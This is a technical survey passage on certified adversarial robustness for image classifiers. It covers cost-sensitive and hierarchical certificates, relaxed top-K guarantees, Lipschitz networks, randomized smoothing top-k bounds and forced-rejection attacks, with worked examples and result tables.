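Cost-sensitive robustness can express that an error is worse in one direction than in the other. Zhang and Evans use a table of costs, in which C_jj′ is the harm done when an attacker makes the classifier label an image of class j as j′. A zero means that error doesn't matter. An image of class j passes if the certifier can prove that no label with a positive cost overtakes j within the ε-ball.

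The costs also enter the training loss. Let J_jj′ be the certified lower limit on the lead of the true label j over j′ within the ball. Zhang and Evans add to the usual cross-entropy a multiple of

log(1 + the sum of C_jj′ · exp(−J_jj′) over all j′ with a positive cost).

A high-cost label with a small or negative J_jj′ makes this term large, so training increases that J_jj′ first. Labels with zero cost add nothing to the sum.

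The certificates use the convex relaxation method KW and the L∞ norm, with ε = 0.2 for MNIST digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of relevant test images that KW could not certify against the listed errors.

| Errors with a cost | Trained against all errors | Trained with costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 labelled as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 labelled as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
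| Any odd digit labelled as another digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| Frog labelled as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Dog labelled as any other class | 57.20% | 28.90% |

The improvement is greatest when few errors matter. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed on MNIST and rose on CIFAR-10, where training against every error had lowered it substantially. In another test, based loosely on cheque forgery, changing a digit into a larger one had a cost equal to the square of the difference, and other changes had no cost. The average cost per image fell from 2.245 to 0.947.

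Unlike an affinity certificate, a cost-sensitive certificate depends on the true label, which is unknown when the classifier is in use. Using the predicted label instead would apply the wrong costs whenever the prediction is wrong. For example, if a classifier calls a malignant tumour benign, the certifier would use the low cost of labelling a benign tumour as malignant. Cost-sensitive robustness is therefore more useful for training and comparing classifiers than for deciding whether to accept a particular prediction.

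Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted the idea to larger networks. Smoothing normally compares how often noisy copies of an image receive the top label with how often they receive the runner-up. Their certificate compares the top label with the most frequent costly label instead:

radius = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_top) − Φ⁻¹(p_costly)),

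where σ is the amount of noise, p_top and p_costly are the shares of noisy copies with each label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5, the top label gets 60% of the copies, a harmless runner-up 35% and a costly label 5%. Ignoring sampling error, the ordinary radius is 0.16 and the cost-sensitive one 0.47.

On CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues compared their method with Zhang and Evans's for a single type of serious error, using the ℓ2 norm with ε = 0.25. Certified robustness against that error was almost the same (93.5% for Xin and colleagues' method and 92.4% for Zhang and Evans's), but overall accuracy was 80.9% for the former and 61.2% for the latter.

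They also tested it on photographs of skin lesions, weighting the error of labelling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. At ε = 0.5, certified cost-sensitive robustness was 34.4%, compared with 21.1% for the best training method that treats both errors alike. With only two labels, the runner-up to "malignant" is always "benign", so the cost-sensitive radius is the same as the ordinary one and the improvement must come from training. But the classifier recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions even without an attack.

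### Falling back to a coarser label

Image segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, but a certifier based on smoothing may have to leave many pixels unlabeled. AdaptiveCertify, the algorithm from *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, gives an uncertain pixel a broader label instead. Its labels form a tree in which "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" belongs to "dynamic obstacle".

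For each pixel, the algorithm uses a first batch of noisy copies to compare the average probabilities of the two leading labels. The closer they are, the broader the level of the tree it selects. It then draws a second batch and tests whether the chosen label's share exceeds a threshold, such as 75%. Reusing the copies that determined the level would make the test invalid. Suppose the model labels a pixel "car" in 45 copies, "truck" in 35 and "bus" in 20. No exact label reaches the threshold, but all 100 labels fall under "vehicle".

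As with affinity sets, broad groups make certification too easy. To correct for this, the paper scores each pixel by how specific its label is. A correct label that covers g of n exact classes scores

1 − log(g) / log(n),

and a wrong or missing label scores 0. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, a correct exact label scores 1, a correct label that covers four classes scores about 0.53, and one that covers all 19 scores 0. The table compares AdaptiveCertify with SegCertify, which uses only exact labels, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.22 on 200 images from each dataset.

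| Dataset | Pixels left without a label: SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Average score: SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 14% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ACDC | 27% | 22% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| PASCAL-Context | 31% | 26% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 28% | 18% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On COCO-Stuff-10K, which has 171 classes, the share of unlabelled pixels fell by more than a third, but the score rose by only 0.02. Most of the newly labelled pixels therefore add little information. Certified accuracy under affinity robustness does not correct for this, and counts a correct pair of labels as much as a correct single label. The same score would work for affinity robustness, with g as the size of the certified set.

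The two guarantees also group labels differently. In the tree, each label has only one parent, so "left" could not share one group with "hard left" and another with "clear of conflict" at the same level. AdaptiveCertify also returns the whole group, whereas an affinity classifier may be able to narrow it to {bus, truck}. But AdaptiveCertify adds up the votes within a group and does not need any top-k set to be stable. The Lipschitz networks in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* certify exact pixel labels about 600 times faster than smoothing, and set margins could in principle extend these certificates to groups of labels.

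A tree of concepts can also group labels that an application needs to distinguish. On PASCAL-Context, the network was often uncertain between "grass", "mountain" and "sky", which the tree groups as "nature". "Nature" is a sensible answer for sorting holiday photographs, but a drone must distinguish open sky from a mountain in its path.

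## How rejection rates and certified accuracy change

Relaxing the guarantee cannot raise a given network's rejection rate, because every strictly robust input is also RTK robust. A lower rate is therefore not an achievement in itself, and it matters less than how often the newly accepted inputs get a correct answer, how informative that answer is, and whether a better network could have accepted the same inputs under the strict guarantee.

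Leino and Fredrikson ran the main experiments on three image datasets, with ε = 0.141 in the ℓ2 norm. They trained a separate GloRo Net for each guarantee:

- For EuroSAT, they trained a strict network, an RT3 network and two affinity networks, one for each of their collections of affinity sets.
- For CIFAR-100, they trained a strict network, an RT5 network and an affinity network based on the 20 superclasses.
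- For Tiny-ImageNet, they trained only an RT5 network and took the strict results from the earlier GloRo experiments.

The networks were small. The EuroSAT and CIFAR-100 networks had two convolutional layers and two hidden dense layers, and all training ran on a single graphics card.

Relaxation lowered rejection rates and raised certified accuracy. Leino and Fredrikson report two of the differences in rejection rate as 16% and 6%, which appear to be relative changes, not percentage points. If the rejection rate fell from 50% to 42%, for example, that would be a relative fall of 16%, but only eight more images in every hundred would be accepted.

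### What counts as a correct answer

An input can have several stable sets, so measuring RTK accuracy requires a rule for choosing one. Leino and Fredrikson use the largest certified set with at most K labels, which is the loosest choice. An answer counts as correct if the true label is in that set.

In the earlier example with logits 5, 3, 2.5 and 0, both {A} and {A, B, C} are stable for K = 3. If the true label is C, the answer counts as correct because C is in the larger set. But a program that returns the smallest stable set, the most informative one, would return {A}, which does not contain C.

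The strict criterion would also count this image as certified but wrong. Switching to RT3 therefore turns an error into a success without changing the network or its logits. Certified accuracy under RTK robustness resembles top-K accuracy in this respect, and comparing it directly with strict certified accuracy makes the relaxed network look better than it is.

Scoring the smallest stable set instead would make the test match the answer a user sees. This accuracy could not exceed the published figure, because the loosest set always contains the smallest.

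### Answers that are certified but wrong

Every test image is either rejected, certified and correct, or certified and wrong. The last share is therefore

100% − rejection rate − certified accuracy.

For a relaxed network, it consists of images whose true label is missing even from the loosest set.

| Dataset | Relaxed guarantee | Certified but wrong, strict network | Certified but wrong, relaxed network |
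|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | RT3, 10 classes | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | RT5, 100 classes | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | RT5, 200 classes | 13.7% | 27.6% |

A relaxed network accepts more images, which creates more opportunities for error, but it can also output several labels, which makes each answer more likely to include the true one. The second effect was stronger on EuroSAT, the first was much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, and the two cancelled out on CIFAR-100.

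The size of K relative to the number of classes may explain part of the pattern. Three labels are 30% of the classes in EuroSAT, while five labels are 5% of the classes in CIFAR-100 and 2.5% in Tiny-ImageNet. Three labels drawn at random would include the true EuroSAT label 30% of the time. But three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and they also differ in difficulty.

Because the three shares add up to 100%, the table also shows how much of the reduction in rejections turned into correct answers. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose by almost exactly as much as the rejection rate fell. On EuroSAT, it rose by 2.8 percentage points more than the rejection rate fell, because some images moved from wrong to correct. On Tiny-ImageNet, it rose by 13.9 points less than the rejection rate fell.

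Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. If a person examines every rejected image, a rejection takes a little time, while a certified wrong answer may go unnoticed. A certified error is stable, so sending a slightly altered copy of the image would not reveal it.

### What the strict Tiny-ImageNet network rejected

The strict results help explain the rise in errors. Leino and Fredrikson list a certified accuracy of 22.4%, a rejection rate of 63.9% and a clean accuracy of 34.6%. Clean accuracy is the share of images whose top label is correct when the network answers for every image, without certification. The rest of the table can be calculated from these three figures.

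| Top label | Accepted | Rejected | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22.4% | 12.2% | 34.6% |
| Wrong | 13.7% | 51.7% | 65.4% |
| Total | 36.1% | 63.9% | 100% |

About four in five rejected images had a wrong top label, so rejection was filtering out errors, although its purpose is to detect instability. The network was correct on 62% of the images it accepted, compared with 35% of all images. A network that accepts more of the rejected images can answer most of them correctly only if their true labels rank just below first, inside a stable set.

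Many rejections of correctly labelled images also seem to come from loose bounds. In the original experiments, Leino and colleagues found that 32.3% of the test images kept their correct label under a standard attack. About 10% of the test images withstood the attack but had no certificate, while the attack changed the correct label of only about 3%. A stronger attack might have changed more labels, but a tighter bound could probably have certified some of the images that withstood this one, without any relaxation.

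The comparison between the two Tiny-ImageNet networks is the least controlled of the three. The paper by Leino and colleagues gives the same certified accuracy of 22.4%, but a clean accuracy of 35.5% rather than 34.6%. It gives no rejection rate, so the 63.9% must come from a separate calculation. The discrepancy of about one point in clean accuracy cannot explain the rise of 13.9 points in certified errors, but differences in training might explain part of it. The strict network had 800 passes through the training data and five rounds of power iteration per batch, while Leino and Fredrikson gave the RT5 network 200 passes and two rounds.

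The networks in the other comparisons are more closely matched. The strict and RT5 networks for CIFAR-100 had the same structure, number of passes, batch size and schedule for the rejection penalty's weight, λ. On EuroSAT, λ started at 0.01 for the strict network and at 1.0 for the RT3 network, and the affinity networks were trained with plain cross-entropy. Differences between the EuroSAT networks may therefore be due to the loss as well as the guarantee.

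### An easier criterion or a better network

Relaxation could improve the results in two ways. The same network would pass on more images because the criterion is easier to meet. Training might also produce a better network because it no longer has to separate related labels. For example, a network that doesn't have to distinguish maples from oaks might learn to distinguish trees from flowers more reliably.

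One result from CIFAR-100 bears on the second possibility. Of the images that the strict network rejected, 5% received a top-1 certificate from the RT5 network. These images passed the original strict test on the RT5 network, so the easier criterion can't explain why they were certified. Any other image that the RT5 network recovered from this group came with a set of two to five labels.

The 5% is a gross gain, however, and a fair comparison would subtract any images that had a strict certificate from the first network but lost it in the second. Two strict networks trained from different random starting points would also disagree about some borderline images. The share of images that one rejects and the other accepts would show how much of the 5% is due to chance.

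A simpler way to separate the two effects would be to apply the RT5 test to the strict network. The logits would not change, so any change in the results would come from the criterion alone. The remaining difference from the RT5 network's results would come from training. This comparison requires no new training and hardly any computation, since the strict network already has all the Lipschitz constants the test needs.

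### Highways

The EuroSAT highway images most closely match the original motive for relaxation. The strict network rejected 39% of the images labelled "highway". Relaxation recovered 72% of those, or about 28% of all highway images, leaving about 11% without a certificate.

Many of the recovered images may have had two correct labels, one for the road and one for the land it crosses. But with a set such as {highway, river}, the network may also have accepted an image of a road with no river in it. Both cases count as successes in the recovery rate, though only the first involves an arbitrary choice between correct labels. Relabelling the recovered images with every land type they show would distinguish the two cases.

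### Related labels on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, 78% of the RT5 network's certified sets fell within a single superclass. The network could have grouped any labels, and two different labels drawn at random share a superclass only 4% of the time, so the 78% figure suggests that the network usually confused related things.

Any single-label sets counted in the 78% would raise it, because they fit inside a superclass automatically. Leino and Fredrikson's appendix shows a random sample of 54 images that the network classified correctly and certified with more than one label. Of these sets, 32 (59%) fit inside a superclass. This is further below 78% than chance should produce in a sample of this size, so the 78% may include single-label sets.

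The other 22 sets vary in quality:

- Eight sets mix the dataset's two vehicle superclasses, which separate buses from streetcars. A set such as {bus, streetcar} is sensible even though it crosses the official boundary.
- Some sets contain objects with a similar shape or colour, such as {plate, clock}, {wardrobe, television} and {poppy, tulip, orange, rose}.
- A few have no obvious connection, such as {skyscraper, dolphin} and {crab, motorcycle}.

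The network's groups can also be narrower than the official ones. Seven sets contain only trees, but none includes the palm, which is in the same superclass and looks quite different from an oak or a maple.

On CIFAR-100, most of these sets probably reflect uncertainty about one correct label rather than images with several correct labels. A tree can't be both a maple and an oak, but the two are hard to tell apart in a picture 32 pixels wide. Relaxation that lets the network express this uncertainty can be useful, but it can't be justified by arguing that the choice of label is arbitrary.

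### How large the sets are

Neither certified accuracy nor the rejection rate accounts for the size of the sets. A network that returns one correct label for every image gets the same score as a network that returns five labels, one of them correct. Leino and Fredrikson give no average set size, so their results don't show how much information users lose in exchange for fewer rejections.

The sample of 54 images gives a rough idea.

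| Labels in the set | Number of images | Information score of a correct set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.65 |

The sets contain 2.7 labels on average. The last column gives the score used for AdaptiveCertify in the previous section, 1 − log(g)/log(n), with g labels in the set and n = 100 classes. The sample averages 0.79, compared with 1 for a correct single label and 0 for a rejection. By this measure, a correct set on CIFAR-100 preserves most of the information in an exact answer. A set of the same size scores lower on a dataset with fewer classes. With ten classes, a set of two labels scores 0.70 and a set of three scores 0.52.

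The score treats all labels alike, so it doesn't measure whether a set is useful for a particular task. The sample also leaves out single-label answers and errors. If single-label sets are common, the average size of all certified sets must be below 2.7, but estimating it would require knowing what fraction of the sets have one label. A full evaluation would list the number of certified sets of each size and the accuracy at each size.

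### Better networks under the strict guarantee

Since 2021, researchers have greatly raised strict certified accuracy by improving the networks themselves. Some early gains came from simple changes. Leino and colleagues raised certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 15.6% to 22.4%, mainly by replacing ReLU units with units that sort pairs of numbers. Sorting keeps both numbers, whereas ReLU sets negative ones to zero.

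*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a much larger 1-Lipschitz network built with orthogonal matrices. These matrices remove a major source of slack in the layer-by-layer bound, because no linear layer stretches one direction more than another.

The matrices are hard to keep orthogonal during training, because an ordinary training step would change them into matrices that stretch some directions. Many earlier methods recompute each orthogonal matrix from a set of unconstrained numbers, which is slow in a large network. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by one that is very nearly a rotation. Small errors accumulate, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

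The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which compute weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

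The next table compares three generations of networks at ε = 36/255, the same distance as in the relaxed experiments. BRONet is from 2025, and the LipNeXt version has 256 million parameters. None of the three used additional synthetic images.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net (2021) | 77.0% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 22.4% |
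| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 45.5% | 35.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, strict certified accuracy rose by 12.6 percentage points in five years, with one label per answer. The networks became more accurate and also certified a larger share of their correct answers, up from 63% to 77% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 76% to 86% on CIFAR-10. Better networks can therefore certify some of the images that the GloRo Nets rejected in 2021, without weakening the guarantee.

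More training data also raises certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, adding synthetic images raises the accuracy of the same LipNeXt network from 44.1% to 51.2%. A version twice as large reaches 55.2% with synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, the larger version reaches 81.7%.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reports what it describes as the first deterministic certified accuracy for full ImageNet. It uses the whole validation set, whereas earlier work with randomized smoothing had tested only 1% or 2% of it. Hu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.0% for LiResNet, the type of network used in that paper, and 41.2% for their own network with two billion parameters, which has a clean accuracy of 57.0%.

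That clean accuracy is far below the 91.33% of EVA-02, the uncertified network that Volkov and colleagues tested. One obstacle to closing the gap is attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine parts of an input. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the usual certificate doesn't apply. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

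The newer results also show where relaxation might still help. LipNeXt labels 10.5% of the Tiny-ImageNet test images correctly but cannot certify them. A perfect certifier could recover at most that share without changing the network's predictions. LipNeXt mislabels another 54.5%. A relaxed guarantee could count some of these as correct if the true label ranks just below the top, but the user would then have to accept a set of labels instead of one.

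The set certificate for a network like LipNeXt depends only on the sorted logits and the allowance √2·ε, so anyone with the trained network could test this by calculating its RTK rejection rate, without retraining it. The result might underestimate the benefit of relaxation, because LipNeXt is trained for the strict guarantee, which requires the top label to have a wide lead over every other label.

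### Attacks that force a rejection

Rejection rates are usually measured on unaltered test images. Even when every certificate is valid, an attacker can cause more rejections by changing images until the classifier returns ⊥. These are called degradation attacks because they make the classifier less useful without making it return a wrong label.

A strict classifier can reject an altered image x′ even when the original image x has a certificate, because it receives only x′ and tests the ε-ball around it. That ball can contain points up to 2ε from x, so the certificate at x does not cover all of them. In the earlier example where a perturbation reduces A's lead from 1.5 to 0.7, A still ranks first, but a strict classifier rejects the altered image because it requires a lead above 1.

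A certificate for twice the distance rules this out. If label j leads every rival i by more than 2ε·K_ji at x, moving by ε to x′ reduces that lead by at most ε·K_ji. The lead at x′ is still more than ε·K_ji, so the classifier accepts x′ with the same label.

Certified accuracy at two distances, one double the other, therefore gives an upper limit on the damage. Hu and colleagues report results for ε = 36/255 and 72/255. The last column below shows the share of test images that LipNeXt certifies correctly at the smaller distance but not at the larger.

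| Dataset | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Possibly open to forced rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 58.8% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 35.0% | 25.9% | 9.1% |

Between a fifth and just over a quarter of the certified correct answers may therefore be exposed. The true share may be smaller, since an attacker has to find a change that reduces the lead almost as fast as the bound allows. A larger network doesn't necessarily reduce the exposure. On CIFAR-10, a version of LipNeXt with a quarter as many parameters certifies fewer images at 36/255 (71.2%) but slightly more at 72/255 (59.2%).

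For a fixed network, relaxing the guarantee cannot make forced rejection easier. Any altered image that passes the strict test also passes the RTK test, so any attack that forces ⊥ from the relaxed classifier also forces it from the strict one. An attack can also force ⊥ from the strict classifier alone. Suppose classes A, B, C and D have logits 5, 3.5, 1 and 0, and gaps can change by at most 1 within the ball. A's lead over B is 1.5 and could fall to 0.5, so the strict classifier may reject an altered version of the image. But B's lead over C is 2.5 and stays at 1.5 or more, so an RT2 classifier accepts every altered version in the ball, at worst with the set {A, B} instead of {A}.

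An RTK classifier is safe from forced rejection at an input if at least one of its K gaps is more than twice the allowance. An attacker may still be able to force rejection at other inputs, including some that only the relaxed classifier accepts. For example, with the logits 5, 4.5, 3.2 and 0, a strict classifier rejects the image, but an RT2 classifier accepts the set {A, B} because B leads C by 1.3. An attacker may be able to force a rejection by reducing that lead to below 1 while keeping A and B nearly tied.

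Relaxation may therefore increase the number of accepted images that an attacker can turn into rejections, even though it cannot increase the total number of rejections under attack. This comparison assumes the same logits in both cases, but relaxed training changes them, so we would have to attack both trained networks to learn which one rejects more altered images.

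## Certifying label sets with random noise

A Lipschitz certificate requires a network with small, known Lipschitz constants, which usually means training one for the purpose. Randomized smoothing counts votes instead, using only the labels that a classifier returns for noisy copies of an image. Each label i has a probability p_i of being returned for a copy with Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier ranks labels by these probabilities instead of by logits, and its top-k set contains the k most probable labels.

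### How far a label can fall

Jia and colleagues build their top-k certificate on a limit to how much a perturbation can change one label's probability. Moving an image by a distance r moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the standard deviation of the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap. A label with probability p at the original image therefore has a probability at the moved image between

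Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For p = 0.45, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.16, the range is 0.33 to 0.58. The label loses most if the classifier returns it only on one side of a flat boundary and the perturbation moves the cloud straight away from that side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other arrangement is worse.

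A label l stays first as long as its lowest possible probability exceeds the highest possible probability of its strongest rival. This gives the usual top-1 radius, (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(p_rival)). For larger k, label l drops out of the top k only if k rivals all overtake it, so it is enough to certify that the weakest of them stays below l.

Let q_1 ≤ … ≤ q_k be the probabilities of the k strongest rivals. One limit on the weakest comes from q_1 alone. Another comes from adding rivals together. The smallest of several numbers can't exceed their average, so the certifier can treat the t weakest rivals as a single label, apply the limit to their total probability and divide by t. The certified radius R_l is the solution of

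Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R_l/σ) = the smallest value of Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_1 + … + q_t) + R_l/σ) / t, for t from 1 to k.

Take a photograph of a highway crossing a pasture, with σ = 0.5. Suppose that the classifier returns "highway" for 45% of the noisy copies, "pasture" for 45%, "river" for 8% and "forest" for 2%. For k = 1 the radius is 0, because "highway" and "pasture" are tied. For k = 2 the rivals of "highway" are "river" and "pasture":

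| Rivals counted | Total probability | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| River alone (t = 1) | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| River and pasture (t = 2) | 0.53 | 0.16 |

Both radii are valid, so the certifier uses the larger. "Highway" stays in the top two for every perturbation shorter than 0.32, more than twice the ε of 0.141 used in the GloRo experiments.

The sum doesn't help in this example, but it does when the rivals are about equally strong. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Bounding each rival separately gives the first label a top-2 radius of 0.068. At a distance of 0.089, either rival could reach 0.36 and the first label could fall to 0.33. But the two rivals together can't have more than 0.67, so they can't both be above 0.33, and the radius grows to 0.089. CostCert uses the same argument to count how many votes an attacker would need to lift two labels above "panda".

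Jia and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight. For any longer perturbation, there is some classifier with exactly these label probabilities for which l drops out of the top k, so no proof that uses only the probabilities can certify a larger radius. The network in use may still be robust beyond this radius, but proving that would require knowing more about the network.

### Estimating the probabilities

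The certifier cannot compute the p_i exactly, so it estimates them from noisy copies, 100,000 per image in these experiments. It needs a lower bound on p_l and upper bounds on the probabilities of the rival labels. Jia and colleagues compute a separate confidence bound for each label and divide the permitted error rate of 0.001 among all the labels, so that the bounds all hold simultaneously with at least 99.9% probability. The equation has no closed-form solution for t above 1, so they use binary search to find a radius just below the exact solution.

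The number of copies affects the radius more for some images than others. With 1,000 possible labels, the radius of 0.32 in the highway example shrinks to about 0.31 with 100,000 copies and to about 0.2 with 1,000 copies.

A common shortcut estimates only p_l and assumes that a single rival might have all of the remaining probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that for top-1 certificates the shortcut is useless when p_l is one half or less, which is precisely the situation of an image with two equally good labels. It does better for larger k, because several rivals then have to share what is left. The equation simplifies to

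R_l = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))),

which is positive whenever p_l is above 1/(k + 1). For "highway" and k = 2, this gives 0.15, about half the radius from the full set of bounds. Jia and colleagues found that separate bounds work better at small radii and the shortcut at large ones, where p_l is high and little probability remains for the rivals.

### Top-k scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The next table shows certified top-k accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5. An image counts if its true label provably stays in the top k.

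| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 46.6% | | 57.8% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | |

On ImageNet, moving from one label to three adds 11.2 percentage points, and moving from three to five adds another 5. The gain on CIFAR-10 looks larger, but three labels are almost a third of its classes.

These scores can be used to estimate RTK robustness but do not measure it, since the true label can stay in the top five while every top-k set changes. An image with a top-1 certificate for its true label also passes the RT5 test. If a stable set of at most five labels contains the true label, that label never leaves the top five. If accuracy is scored by the largest stable set, as in Leino and Fredrikson's experiments, certified RT5 accuracy on ImageNet should therefore lie between 46.6% and 62.8% for the same label probabilities.

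The scores date from 2020 and come from ResNet classifiers that are weak by current standards. Newer systems remove the noise with a diffusion model and then run a strong classifier on the result. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a transformer of 305 million, and uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports a top-1 accuracy of 88.6% on clean ImageNet images for the BEiT classifier in its experiments. Because the top-k theorem uses only the label counts, it applies to such systems without changes.

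### Certifying a set without the true label

The smallest R_l among the top k labels certifies top-k robustness for one fixed k, and calculating it doesn't require the true label. To certify RTK robustness, Leino and Fredrikson suggest repeating this calculation for every k from 1 to K.

A naive implementation takes k runs for each k, so the number of runs grows as K², and each run needs 100,000 passes through the network. Leino and Fredrikson estimate that this would take about a minute per image on hardware like theirs, and they leave a more efficient method to future work.

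Most of that cost is avoidable. The noisy copies don't depend on k or on the label in question, so one batch can serve every run. The calculation also gets simpler for a whole set, because the set changes only if some outside label overtakes some member. The top-k set is therefore stable within

R^k = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(the k-th highest probability) − Φ⁻¹(the next highest)).

| k | Top-k set in the example | Radius |
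|---|---|---|
| 1 | {highway} | 0 |
| 2 | {highway, pasture} | 0.32 |
| 3 | {highway, pasture, river} | 0.16 |

An RT3 classifier would accept this image at ε = 0.141, with {highway, pasture} as the smallest stable set. The program can choose k after seeing the counts if the confidence bounds hold for all labels together. It also needs lower bounds for up to K labels instead of one, which widens the bounds only slightly.

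Jia and colleagues' procedure for returning a top-k set is less suited to ambiguous images. It compares the counts of each pair of neighbouring labels in the ranking, down to places k and k + 1, and abstains if chance could explain any of the differences. For the highway photograph at k = 2, it would almost always abstain because the counts for "highway" and "pasture" are too close to establish which comes first, even though the set {highway, pasture} is not in doubt. Comparing only the labels in the set with those outside it would solve this.

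Sharing the batch still leaves 100,000 passes per image, while a Lipschitz certificate takes one. Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the cost of smoothing itself:

- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. The result depends on how well the approximation fits.
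- *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the top label's probability in a single pass. It then lowers the prediction by a margin measured on a separate set of images, so that the radius is valid with high probability.

RRISE computes the radius as σ · Φ⁻¹(p) using only the top label's probability, p, so it cannot certify an image whose votes split evenly between two labels. A version for label sets would have to predict several probabilities.

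Smoothing also works poorly unless the network has learned to classify noisy images, usually by training on them. Leino and Fredrikson suggest that a smoothed network may need further changes in training to benefit from the relaxed guarantee.

### Attacks on a few pixels

An ℓ2 certificate is a poor defence against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. Turning one black pixel white moves a colour image by √3, about 1.73, and turning five white moves it by 3.87, well beyond the radius of 0.5 used in the earlier scores. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) certifies top-k predictions against such attacks by hiding pixels instead of adding noise.

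Each copy of the image keeps e randomly chosen pixels and replaces the rest with a fixed value. If the attacker changes r of the d pixels, a copy contains at least one changed pixel with probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e),

where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels out of d. All other copies are the same as before the attack. The probability of any label, or any group of labels, therefore changes by at most Δ. Label l stays in the top k if

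p_l − Δ > the smallest value of (q_1 + … + q_t + Δ) / t, for t from 1 to k.

The ImageNet experiments keep 1,000 of about 50,000 pixels, so changing five pixels affects 9.6% of the copies. Suppose the copies of the highway photograph again give probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.08 and 0.02. "Highway" falls to 0.354 at worst and "river" rises to 0.176 at most, so "highway" stays in the top two. Ignoring sampling error, this holds for up to ten changed pixels.

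| Five changed pixels | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-3, converted from an ℓ2 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60.8% | 69.2% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 78.0% | 0.4% |

The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images from each dataset. Most of the improvement comes from matching the noise to the attack, because the ℓ2 certificate must also cover changes spread over the whole image. The certified number of pixels is the best possible for k = 1 and within one pixel of the best possible for larger k.

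Hiding parts of the input also works for text. *RobustMask* (2025) certifies search results against an attacker who replaces words in a document to push it up the ranking. The certificate proves that a document outside the top K stays outside, rather than that a particular label stays inside. Other recent work still certifies only the top result. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), for example, certifies that the text a system ranks as the best match for an image stays the best match.

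### Keeping a minimum number of true labels

The classifiers discussed so far are trained with one label per image, even if they return several. Multi-label classifiers are trained on images with several recorded labels, such as a street scene with a car, a bicycle and a person. An attack on a multi-label classifier can partly succeed by removing one correct label from the output and leaving the others.

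Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, present what they describe as the first certified defence for such classifiers. The base classifier returns k′ labels for each noisy copy, and p_i is now the chance that label i is among them. The smoothed classifier returns the k labels with the highest p_i. Given a set L of true labels and a distance R, the certificate finds a number e such that, for every x′,

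‖x − x′‖ ≤ R implies that at least e labels from L are in F^k(x′).

We can get such a number by applying the earlier top-k theorem to each true label separately and counting the labels it certifies. But this count is often too low, because an attacker who can remove either of two labels can't necessarily remove both at once.

The proof of the joint certificate works backwards from a successful attack:

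1. Suppose that fewer than e labels from L are in the top k at x′.
2. The other places, at least k − e + 1 of them, then belong to labels outside L.
3. All of these outside labels rank above the e-th highest label from L, which is not in the top k.
4. The e-th highest label from L therefore has no more votes than the (k − e + 1)-th highest outside label.
5. If the bounds on the probabilities rule this out for every x′ within R, no such attack exists.

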